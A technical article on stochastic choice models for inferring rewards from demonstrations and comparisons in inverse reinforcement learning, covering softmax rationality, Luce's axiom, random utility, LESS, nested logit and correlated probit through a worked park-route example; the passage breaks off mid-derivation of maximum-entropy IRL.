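# Stochastic choice models for learning rewards from demonstrations and preferences

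## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why perfect choice is not assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. In the inverse problem, researchers observe the behaviour and try to infer the reward function. Economists have studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two fields separately arrived at nearly the same formulas.

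The practical reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Almost anyone can show a robot how to clean a table, but it is hard to decide how much reward the robot should get for each stage. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality.

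Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. This assumption is the choice model, also called the "behavioural model" in the inverse reinforcement learning literature, which gives the probability of each possible choice for each possible reward function. The simplest choice model assumes that people always pick the best available option. The field started with this assumption, but it quickly fails on real data.

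### Terms, and a walk through a park

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A state s is the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the person can do in it. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after that action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that one arriving t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. (Economists often write β for the discount, a letter that machine-learning papers on choice tend to keep for something else.)

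A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest expected return a person could obtain from state s. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, so V\*(s) is the largest value of Q\*(s, a) over all actions a.

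The data are mainly demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produced. A comparison is the person's answer when asked which of two trajectories is better. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed choices if that function were the true one. The prior is the probability an observer gives each reward function before seeing any choices. The posterior is the probability afterwards, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

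As a small example, a walker crosses a park by one of three routes. Route A takes 4 steps, 2 of them over a flower bed. Route B takes 6 steps and route C takes 8, and both avoid the flower bed. Each step has a reward of −1, or −1 − w if it is over the flower bed, where w is 0 if the walker does not mind trampling flowers and 2 if the walker does. The walk is short, so γ can be 1.

| Route | Steps | Flower squares | Return if w = 0 | Return if w = 2 |
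|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| C | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

At the park gate V\* is −4 if w = 0 and −6 if w = 2, while Q\* for setting off along C is −8 either way. An observer who knows the map has to work out w by watching the walker.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, sees optimal behaviour, and must infer the reward function behind it. Two of their three algorithms start from the complete policy, while the third uses only a finite set of trajectories.

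Their central result is a test for whether a given reward function makes a given policy optimal. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out on lecture slides, is short. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the observed action in every state a₁. Write P for the matrix of transition probabilities under an action, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. Following the policy for ever is worth V = R + γP(a₁)V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if switching to another action never leads, on average, to better next states. The immediate reward R(s) is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves, for every other action a,

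(P(a₁) − P(a)) (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

This is a set of linear inequalities in R, so a standard linear-programming routine can search for solutions. The problem is that it has many solutions.

When R = 0, the left side of the formula is zero whatever the person did. A reward that is zero everywhere, or any other constant, makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this ambiguity among the primary challenges of the field. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out, Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so the ambiguity does not come from scarce data.

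Ng and Russell knew this and proposed tie-breakers. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), describes the two main ones. The first is to choose, among the rewards that pass the test, one under which the observed action beats the runner-up by as much as possible. The second is to choose small rewards over large ones. These work rather well in the park example. Suppose the walker takes B, and let w be any number. B beats A by 2w − 2 and beats C by 2, so its lead over the runner-up grows with w until w = 2 and then stops. A light penalty on size then selects w = 2. The all-zero reward is ruled out because it gives B no lead. But these preferences for clear winners and small numbers are heuristics, and the walker may not share them.

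### One wrong turn

Under perfect choice, a single walk along B is enough to decide between the two earlier candidates, w = 0 and w = 2. It proves that w = 2, because with w = 0 the walker would have taken A. Similarly, a single walk along A proves that w = 0. A walk along C rules out both candidates and every other value of w, since C has two more steps than B and no fewer flowers. Even if the observer has already seen nineteen walks along B, one walk along C still rules out every value.

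The observer could add more rewards to the list. If they include the all-zero reward, it is now the only one left, and the nineteen sensible walks have no effect on the conclusion. If they include a reward for long walks, C alone would establish that the walker enjoys the exercise. Both conclusions seem far too strong for one afternoon's evidence.

Variation in behaviour causes trouble even when no one makes an outright blunder. Except in exact ties, an optimal policy has one action per state, yet different people in the same observed state do different things. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". In the park, A is a best route only if w is at most 1, and B only if w is at least 1. One walk along each route is therefore enough to fix w at exactly 1, the only value at which the walker is indifferent between them.

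Real people are not optimal in the required sense. They make mistakes and have limited information and cognitive resources (Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) uses navigation and driving records and describes such data as "inherently noisy and imperfect". A choice can also look like a mistake because the observer doesn't know everything that mattered to the person. Perhaps C runs under trees and the day was hot. Then the walker made no mistake, but the observer's reward function has no term for shade.

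One repair keeps the yes-or-no logic but adds slack. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets out a method that retains, for each demonstrator, every reward under which the behaviour falls short of optimal by at most some bound ε. In the park, C falls short by 4 if w = 0 and by 2 if w = 2. The observer therefore still rejects both candidates if ε is below 2, keeps only w = 2 if ε is at least 2 but below 4, and keeps both if ε is 4 or more. The result depends on ε, which someone has to supply from outside. Slack can also make other behaviour less informative. With ε = 2, for example, a walk along B no longer excludes w = 0. Slack does not remove the all-zero reward either, because no behaviour falls short under it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) addresses this problem by picking, from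 the rewards that remain, one that gives the expert a large lead over some poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

### Choices as graded evidence

The more common solution is to make the choice model probabilistic. Every option then has a nonzero probability of being chosen under every candidate reward, so an observation changes the relative probabilities of the candidates without ruling any out. Ramachandran and Amir extended this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) by inferring a probability distribution over all possible reward functions instead of searching for a single one.

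A crude model shows the effect. Suppose the walker takes the best route 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time (invented figures), and the observer starts with even odds on w = 0 and w = 2. A walk along B has likelihood 0.8 if w = 2 and 0.1 if w = 0, so it raises the posterior probability of w = 2 from one half to 8/9, or about 89%. A later walk along A, with the likelihoods reversed, brings the odds back to even. A walk along C has likelihood 0.1 under both candidates and changes nothing. After nineteen walks along B and one along C, the odds favour w = 2 by 8¹⁹ to 1, whereas assuming perfect choice ruled out both candidates. The odds are this extreme largely because the model assumes that the walker errs independently each time, so they are only as trustworthy as that assumption.

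With stochastic choice, the data can also count against the all-zero reward. Under any reasonable version of the model, a walker who is indifferent to everything would spread walks evenly over the three routes. Ten walks in a row along B would then have probability (1/3)¹⁰, compared with 0.8¹⁰ if w = 2, a ratio of more than 6,000 to 1 against indifference. Other ambiguities remain, and no amount of data can resolve some of them.

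The crude model wastes information because it assumes the walker makes every mistake equally often, however much reward it loses. Route C is 4 worse than the best route if w = 0 but only 2 worse if w = 2, so a walk along C should count somewhat in favour of w = 2. The softmax rule, the standard choice model in the field, makes worse mistakes less likely. It gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant.

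*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* criticises probabilistic models because fitting a reward by maximum likelihood (choosing the one that makes the data most probable) tends to put high reward on whatever people do often, even when it is not optimal. For example, if a walker takes C every day out of habit, a flexible enough reward function would give C a high reward. The objection is fair, and it applies when the errors are systematic, because a model of random errors does not account for habits.

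### Imitating a person and learning what the person wants

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ng and Russell named two uses: apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

In apprenticeship learning, the inferred reward is only a means of finding a good policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. When the aim is to learn what someone wants, the inferred reward itself has to be correct. Ramachandran and Amir give preference elicitation as the typical case of this second aim, and Skalse and Abate write mainly with it in mind.

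Economists also need the preferences themselves, since they want to predict what people will do under conditions not yet observed. Rawat and Rust cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at very high rates that varied little. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other rates. A model that merely copied past purchases would have had almost no data from which to make those predictions.

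An error in the inferred reward can be harmless for imitation but harmful for learning what the walker wants. In the park example, suppose the true value of w is 2, but a system concludes from many walks along B that w = 10. Arora and Doshi recommend scoring an inferred reward by how much value is lost, on the true reward, when someone acts on the inferred one. Here the loss is zero because B is the best route under both values, so the system imitates the walker perfectly. Then the gardeners open a fourth route, D, with 3 steps, 1 of which crosses flowers. Its true return is −5, better than B's −6, so the walker would switch. The system calculates D's return as −13, so it stays on B and gets the walker's wishes wrong on every trip.

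Suppose instead that the walker keeps taking C. An imitator takes C too, without having to explain why. A system choosing on the walker's behalf has to decide whether C is a mistake, in which case it should take B or A, or whether the walker likes shade, in which case it should take C. The observed walks are the same in both cases, so the system's conclusion depends on the choice model and the list of candidate rewards, which the researcher chose before observing any walks.

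## The softmax rule: from rewards to choice probabilities

When a person picks one option o from a choice set O, the softmax rule gives that option the probability

P(o | O) = exp(β R(o)) / Σ exp(β R(o′)),

where the sum runs over every option o′ in O. R(o) is the reward of the option as a whole, which for a walk across the park is its return. The sum is the normaliser, and it makes the probabilities add to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly reward governs choice.

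Psychologists call this formula the Luce-Shepard rule, and economists call it multinomial logit. AI researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI.

This example uses the park with β = 1. If w = 0, the returns of A, B and C are −4, −6 and −8. Dividing the three exponentials by the largest gives weights of 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, which sum to 1.154. If w = 2, the returns are −8, −6 and −8, so B has weight 1 and A and C have 0.135 each. Dividing each weight by the sum for that w gives the probabilities.

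| Route | Probability if w = 0 | Probability if w = 2 | What one walk does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.11 | 8.1 to 1 for w = 0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.79 | 6.7 to 1 for w = 2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.11 | 6.7 to 1 for w = 2 |

A walk along C had no effect on the odds under the crude 80/10/10 model. Under the softmax rule, it favours w = 2 exactly as strongly as a walk along B does. The returns of B and C do not depend on w, so a walk along either is evidence about w only because it shows that the walker did not choose A.

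There are at least three ways to derive the rule, and they make quite different assumptions about the person.

### Luce's axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, reached the formula in 1959 from conditions on choice probabilities alone. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives the two conditions in modern form. Positivity requires that, in a choice between any two options, each has some chance. The choice axiom requires that, for every subset S of O that contains o,

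P(o | O) = P(o | S) × P(S | O).

In words, picking o directly is as likely as first narrowing the choice to S and then picking o from S. With w = 2 and β = 1, for example, the walker avoids the flowers with probability 0.89 and then chooses B over C with probability 0.88. The product is 0.79, the probability of B in the table.

The axiom is equivalent to a condition on odds: the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on offer. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the formula follows from it in a few lines. Pick any option r as a reference, and define v(o) as the odds of o against r when only those two are available. Since odds do not depend on the rest of the choice set, P(o | O) = v(o) × P(r | O) in every set that includes r. The probabilities must sum to one, so P(r | O) = 1 / Σ v(o′), and therefore

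P(o | O) = v(o) / Σ v(o′).

If a set lacks r, adding r to it leaves the odds among the other options unchanged, so the result holds there too.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, call v the desirability of an option and obtain the softmax rule by making v the exponential of reward. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so writing v as an exponential assumes nothing by itself. The assumption is that the exponent is β times the reward function the observer wants to infer. The exponential is preferable to, say, desirability proportional to reward if adding the same number of points to every option's reward should leave behaviour unchanged. A given increase in reward must then always multiply desirability by the same factor, and among continuous functions only the exponential does that.

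Luce's derivation does not explain why choices vary. It assumes only that the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the choice set and that no option has probability zero. Even the second assumption is a little odd when taken literally, since it implies that some walkers will wade through the pond to cross the park.

### Perfect choice with hidden noise

Economists usually assume that a person makes no mistakes. In a random utility model, each option has a utility U(o) = R(o) + g(o), where g(o) is a random term that the observer cannot see, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. Economists trace the softmax version of this model to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

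The result depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose each noise term g(o) follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability that g(o) is at most x equals exp(−e^(−βx)). The terms must be independent across options and people and have the same scale, as Bierlaire explains for transport choices in *Logit with multiple alternatives*.

Now fix a value u and ask how likely it is that option o has utility u and beats everything else. The density of U(o) at u is

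β e^(−β(u − R(o))) × exp(−e^(−β(u − R(o)))).

Each rival o′ falls below u with probability exp(−e^(−β(u − R(o′)))). Because the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply and their exponents add up, which gives

β e^(βR(o)) e^(−βu) × exp(−e^(−βu) Z), where Z = Σ exp(β R(o′)).

Finally, we integrate over all values of u. Substituting t = e^(−βu) turns the integral into e^(βR(o)) times the integral of e^(−tZ) from zero to infinity. This second integral equals 1/Z, so the probability that o wins is e^(βR(o)) / Z, which is the softmax rule.

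In this derivation, β measures the noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance as π²/(6β²), so at β = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.28 points. In the park example, the hidden influences on each route are then typically worth a little more than one step of walking.

Random utility models with independent Gumbel noise of equal scale give the same choice probabilities as Boltzmann rationality in every choice set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list random utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, but this holds only when the noise has some other distribution.

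### A fixed average shortfall

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward, R_max, by a fixed amount δ. Many distributions over the options meet this condition. They choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, reasoning that any other choice would build in further assumptions about the person.

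So the problem is to maximise −Σ P(o) log P(o) while keeping Σ P(o) R(o) = R_max − δ and Σ P(o) = 1. With β and λ as the Lagrange multipliers for the two constraints, setting the derivative with respect to P(o) to zero gives

−log P(o) − 1 + β R(o) + λ = 0.

Hence P(o) is a constant times exp(β R(o)), and the constant must be one over the normaliser. The shortfall δ determines β, which goes to infinity as δ approaches zero. β is zero when δ equals the shortfall of someone who picks at random. For larger δ, β is negative and the person tends to pick the worst options.

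Satisficing is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality only if "good enough" describes the person's average reward, with no minimum for any single choice. Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that the two are equivalent is therefore too strong for satisficing in Simon's sense, which sets a minimum for each choice. With w = 0, a walker who accepts any route worth at least −6 would take A or B and never C. The softmax rule gives C some chance and, at β = 1, makes A about seven times as likely as B.

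The derivation fixes δ, but most applications fix β instead and apply it to every candidate reward. At β = 1, the average shortfall is 0.30 points if w = 0 but 0.43 if w = 2. A walker whose average shortfall was 0.30 in both cases would have β = 1 if w = 0 and about 1.22 if w = 2. The difference is small here, but the maximum-entropy argument doesn't justify keeping β constant across rewards or choice sets.

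All three derivations give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from a record of choices which one is right. They differ on whether walking along C is a mistake. In McFadden's account, C was the best route that day, perhaps because of the shade. Jeon and colleagues treat the walker as having lost some reward by taking it, and Luce's axiom implies neither view.

### What β measures

The table shows how the park probabilities change with β.

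| β | A, B, C if w = 0 | A, B, C if w = 2 | Odds for w = 2 after one walk along C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 54 to 1 |

At β = 0, reward has no influence on choices, so the observer learns nothing about it. As β grows, the best option gets nearly all the probability. In the limit, choice is perfect, and each observation implies that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set. A reward function either satisfies these inequalities or doesn't, as in Ng and Russell's approach, and the same problems arise.

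The last column matters most for inference. The same walk along C is weak evidence at β = 0.5 and strong evidence at β = 2, so an observer who assumes too high a β will draw confident conclusions from very little. (How researchers choose or estimate β comes up later, along with models of systematic error.)

β measures rationality only relative to the scale of R, because the formula contains the two only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other changes no probability. A walker with β = 2 who loses 1 point per step and 2 more per flower square behaves exactly like a walker with β = 1 who loses 2 points per step and 4 more per flower square. Their choices cannot show which walker is careful with mild preferences and which is careless with strong ones. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* makes the same point about utility functions, where choices identify only the product of each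 coefficient and the scale parameter. Economists therefore usually set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients.

An observer can still infer the ratio of the penalties from the choices. Both walkers dislike a flower square twice as much as a step. The park example also fixes the scale by assuming that the penalty for a step is always 1 point, so an observer could estimate β from enough walks. But a learned reward function with thousands of parameters usually has no natural unit comparable to the step penalty that would fix its scale.

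Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters when applying the model to a particular situation. Suppose an observer fits the model to Sunday strollers and then uses it to predict commuters' choices. If commuters have the same preferences but are more attentive, the predicted probabilities will be wrong even though the ratios carry over.

### The trouble with near-copies

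Independence of irrelevant alternatives is useful in practice because it lets an economist estimate preferences from existing goods and then predict demand for a new good from its characteristics, as the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) explains. In the park, the observer could predict how popular the new route D will be before it opens. If w = 2, D is worth −5, and at β = 1 the rule gives it a probability of 0.68. The probabilities of the old routes all fall by the same factor, to 0.25 for B and 0.03 each for A and C.

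That proportional shrinking gives wrong predictions when the new option is a copy of an old one. In the usual example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so red and blue buses are equally popular. The softmax rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so each of the three options gets one third. The rule therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus just because some buses were repainted. The Chicago handout credits the example to McFadden, but Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, attribute it to the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960.

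This affects inference as well as prediction. If hedges divide route B into ten parallel paths, each with 6 steps and no flowers, then at β = 1 and w = 0 the probability of A falls from 0.87 to 0.42, and the ten paths together have probability 0.57. The model predicts that most people who do not mind the flowers will take the longer route because there are ten versions of it.

The hedges changed nothing about the walker or the flowers, yet an observer who applies the rule to these twelve routes now learns too little from some walks and too much from others. A walk along any version of B used to favour w = 2 by 6.7 to 1 and now favours it by only 1.7 to 1, because even a walker who does not mind flowers would probably take one of the ten paths. A walk along A used to favour w = 0 by 8.1 to 1 and now favours it by 32 to 1.

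A careful modeller can spot duplicate options among cars and buses and merge them, but this is harder with trajectories. Bobu and colleagues point out that spaces of trajectories are continuous, so nearly every trajectory has slightly different neighbours. A path between two close obstacles has fewer of them than a path across open ground. The softmax rule counts every neighbour as a separate option.

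### LESS: dividing by the number of neighbours

Bobu and colleagues' repair is a model they call LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It starts from a 2014 proposal by Gul and co-authors, the attribute rule, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it. Adding a second bus splits the bus share and leaves the car alone. LESS treats a trajectory's list of features φ(ξ) as its attribute, so trajectories with identical features share a single portion of probability. It then softens "identical" to "similar":

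p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and s is a similarity score. (The formula leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1.) The authors use a score that falls off with distance in feature space, proportional to exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²). The denominator then measures how crowded the neighbourhood of ξ is. For the ten versions of B it is ten times as large as for A or C, if those two have no close neighbours, so the ten together get the weight that the single route had before.

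The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. LESS becomes the softmax rule both when σ is tiny, because no two trajectories count as similar, and when σ is huge, because all trajectories count as equally similar and the denominators are all the same. Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the crowding scores over a sample of trajectories. As written, their formula has no maximum, because each trajectory counts as its own neighbour and that term grows without limit as σ shrinks. An implementation has to drop the term or set a minimum value for σ.

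To test whether people behave this way, the researchers recruited 80 participants online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a small grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path from start to goal. The control trial had two good paths of equal length, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, plus a bad path through the obstacle that served as the attention check. In the experimental trial, a different group saw two more paths on the right with the same length, colour and number of turns.

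In the control trial, 47.5% of participants chose the left path. From that figure, the softmax rule predicts that 23% will choose it when there are three paths on the right, while LESS predicts no change. In the experimental trial, which had three paths on the right, 41% chose the left path. A chi-square test rejected the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). Both models also predicted an even split among the three right-hand paths, which was somewhat wrong because participants favoured one of them.

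The result is suggestive but weaker than the p-value implies. The groups were small, with the percentages corresponding to 19 of 40 people and 15 of 37. The test also treats the 23% prediction as exact, although it is estimated from the control group's choices and so has sampling error. Comparing the log odds of the two groups, and including the error in both, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The LESS prediction also depends on densities chosen in advance, one for the left path and three for each right-hand path. If the only features had been the ones participants were told to care about, path length and avoiding the obstacle, all four good paths would have been identical. They would have had equal densities, and LESS would also have predicted 23%. The correct prediction came from knowing that people see "left" and "right" as different kinds of path.

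The 41% could reflect noisy individuals or a mixed group, and the data cannot distinguish the two because each person chose only once. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) makes the general point that if 60% of people choose A over B, everyone may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% may always choose A and the rest always B. Here, about half of the participants might simply like going left and the others right. Extra paths on the right would then leave the left share unchanged, as LESS predicts, even though nobody chose at random or considered similarity. To find out whether LESS describes one person's variability, researchers would have to watch the same person choose many times.

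### Does the better choice model give better inferences?

Bobu and colleagues then tested inference on simulated demonstrations in a grid world with two objects, where the unknown reward determined whether to stay near each object or away from it. Using eight true rewards and 150 random seeds, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from the softmax rule and another 1,200 from LESS, and analysed every set with both models. On average, the model that had generated the data gave the true reward the higher posterior probability (p < 0.001 in both directions). Inference was therefore less accurate when the model did not match the demonstrator, but finding out which model matches people better requires the study of real people.

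In one simulation, LESS generated a set of demonstrations in which two trajectories lay in a crowded region of feature space and the others in a sparse one. The two groups supported different rewards. The softmax analysis gave little weight to the two crowded trajectories and strongly favored one reward, which happened to be right. The LESS analysis left two rewards plausible. As the authors note, if the misleading trajectories had been in the sparse region, the softmax analysis would have favored the wrong reward just as strongly.

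LESS measures similarity in features, so it could lose its benefit if the robot lacks a feature that people use. The authors tested this by generating demonstrations in which people also regarded trajectories as similar if their average positions were similar, while the robot's features did not include position. LESS still did better than the softmax rule. The authors advise taking this result "with a grain of salt", because if people distinguish all options by some feature that the robot lacks, their behaviour approaches the softmax rule and LESS will be the wrong model.

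Their last test used a real robot arm, which twelve people guided by hand as it carried a coffee mug in three tasks: staying close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person. An arm has too many possible movements to list, so they used random samples of trajectories in the normaliser and checked how much the posterior changed from one sample to another. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and there was no difference at 300 or 1,000. When they analysed the laptop demonstrations together, the softmax rule was more consistent at the smallest sample size. These results don't show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards and a method can be consistently wrong.

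### Letting the noise overlap

LESS changes the formula, but economists more often keep the random utility model and change the noise. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used Gaussian noise in the 1920s, which gives the model now called probit. Replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise does not by itself solve the bus problem. If the car, the red bus and the blue bus have equal average utility and independent noise from the same distribution, then by symmetry each is chosen with probability one third, whatever the shape of that distribution. The problem comes from assuming the noise is independent, because whatever makes someone like the red bus today, such as rain or a lack of parking, makes them like the blue bus too.

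The nested logit model allows for this by grouping similar options into "nests". For the car and two equally good buses, Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/μ_b)),

where μ is the scale of the choice between car and bus, and μ_b is the scale of the choice between the buses. If the scales are equal, the car gets one third, as under the softmax rule. As the ratio falls towards zero the car's share rises to one half, and each bus gets a quarter. EPFL's *Nested logit models* stresses that the ratio has to come from data. Replacing the 2 with a 3 and adjusting for the control group's slight preference for the right, a ratio of about 0.26 reproduces the 41% in Bobu and colleagues' study. This is no great triumph for the nested model, since an adjustable ratio could have matched any share between 23% and 47.5%.

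The correlated probit model is more general. It draws the utilities of all n options from one joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance matrix allows any two options to share as much noise as fits the data. For a pair of options, the probability of choosing i over j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/sᵢⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μᵢ and μⱼ are the mean utilities, and sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Similar options share most of their noise, so sᵢⱼ is small and even a slight difference in mean utility can decide the choice.

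Si describes a snack experiment in which 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over fruit snacks. The softmax rule cannot produce these numbers. It would have to give M&M's a higher reward than fruit snacks, so more than 84% would choose KitKat over fruit snacks. A correlated probit can fit all three percentages if the two chocolates share nearly all their noise. The natural interpretation is that people differ in how much they like chocolate but mostly agree about which chocolate is better. Si shows that a mixture of people with different fixed preferences, each choosing without randomness, also explains the numbers.

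The difficulty is learning the correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that comparisons between two options are not enough. For three or more options, and for any correlated probit model, infinitely many other settings of the means and covariances predict the same probability for every pair. More data of this kind would not help. The buses show why. If all three options are equally good on average, every pairwise choice is even, whether the buses share all of their noise or none of it. Asking people for the best of three does separate the cases: the car wins one third of the time if the noise is independent and half of the time if the buses are identical. The paper proves that this holds in general, so best-of-three answers determine the means and covariances uniquely. (The model first needs a convention for scale and for noise common to all options, since neither affects any choice.)

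The paper also gives an algorithm and shows that the number of answers it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible. The bound is useless as a guide to sample sizes because it contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Three options have six possible orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸.

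In practice the method does better than the bound, but the gains on real data are small. The task was to predict a person's choice between two items from how the same person had ranked four others. On one simulated dataset with strong correlations, the softmax model and a probit model trained on pairs both scored 50%, while a probit model trained on best-of-three answers scored 79%. The real data covered jokes, films and sushi in 16 variants. The best-of-three probit beat the pairwise probit in all 16, but its median accuracy was higher than the softmax model's in only one, a sushi dataset, by 68% to 66%. The paper describes the improvement as modest and attributes its small size to strong average preferences in these datasets.

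The correlations made more difference in choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. The best menu under the softmax model was two kinds of tuna. Under the best-of-three probit, it was one tuna and sea urchin, because people who like one tuna tend to like the other, while sea urchin divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. The probit menu included the favourite of more people in the test data.

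A researcher can estimate a covariance for every pair of items in a short list of sushi, but not for every pair of possible paths across a park or movements of a robot arm. The covariances would have to be a function of the trajectories' features, and the researcher would have to decide, as with LESS, which features make two trajectories seem similar to the person choosing.

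## Demonstrations as choices among trajectories

The park has three routes, so an observer can list them all. Most problems have far more trajectories. Someone who makes twenty moves on a grid, each in one of four directions, has about a trillion to choose from, and the normaliser in a softmax rule over trajectories must sum over all of them. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, made that sum practical. It also derives the softmax rule differently, starting from the averages the observer has measured.

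### Matching averages and assuming nothing else

The method describes each trajectory by a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as steps taken and flower squares crossed, and assumes that the return is a weighted sum of them, R(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ). Abbeel and Ng guarantee that an imitator will do almost as well as the expert if its average feature counts closely match the expert's. This holds because the expected returns of two policies differ by at most ε if their average counts are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector θ has length at most 1 (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

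Many distributions over routes can have the same feature averages. Suppose that of 20 observed walks, 3 follow route A, 15 follow B and 2 follow C. Route A crosses two flower squares and the others cross none, so the average number of flower squares is 0.3. Any distribution that gives A a probability of 0.15 matches that average, however it divides the remaining 0.85 between B and C.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, on the principle that an observer should assume nothing beyond what the data require. Write φ̄ for the observed average counts. The task is to maximise −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) while keeping Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ) = φ̄ and Σ P(ξ) = 1. The same steps as in Jeon and colleagues' derivation, with multipliers θ for the feature counts, give

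P(ξ) = exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(ξ)).

This is the softmax rule over trajectories. Jeon and colleagues fixed the person's average reward, which an observer doesn't know. Here the observer fixes only averages it can measure, and the multipliers are the reward weights. β doesn't appear separately because θ absorbs it.

If the observer counts only flower squares, the method gives B and C equal shares of 0.425. If the observer also counts steps, which average 5.9, the method recovers the observed shares, with a penalty of 1.01 per step and a further 1.81 per flower square. In a park this small, the two averages already determine all three shares, so maximizing entropy has no further effect. With a trillion trajectories and a dozen features, the averages would leave the shares almost entirely undetermined, and maximizing entropy would select one of the many distributions that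 match them.

To find θ, take the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is θ·φ̄ − log Z(θ), and differentiate it. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model predicts, so the gradient is

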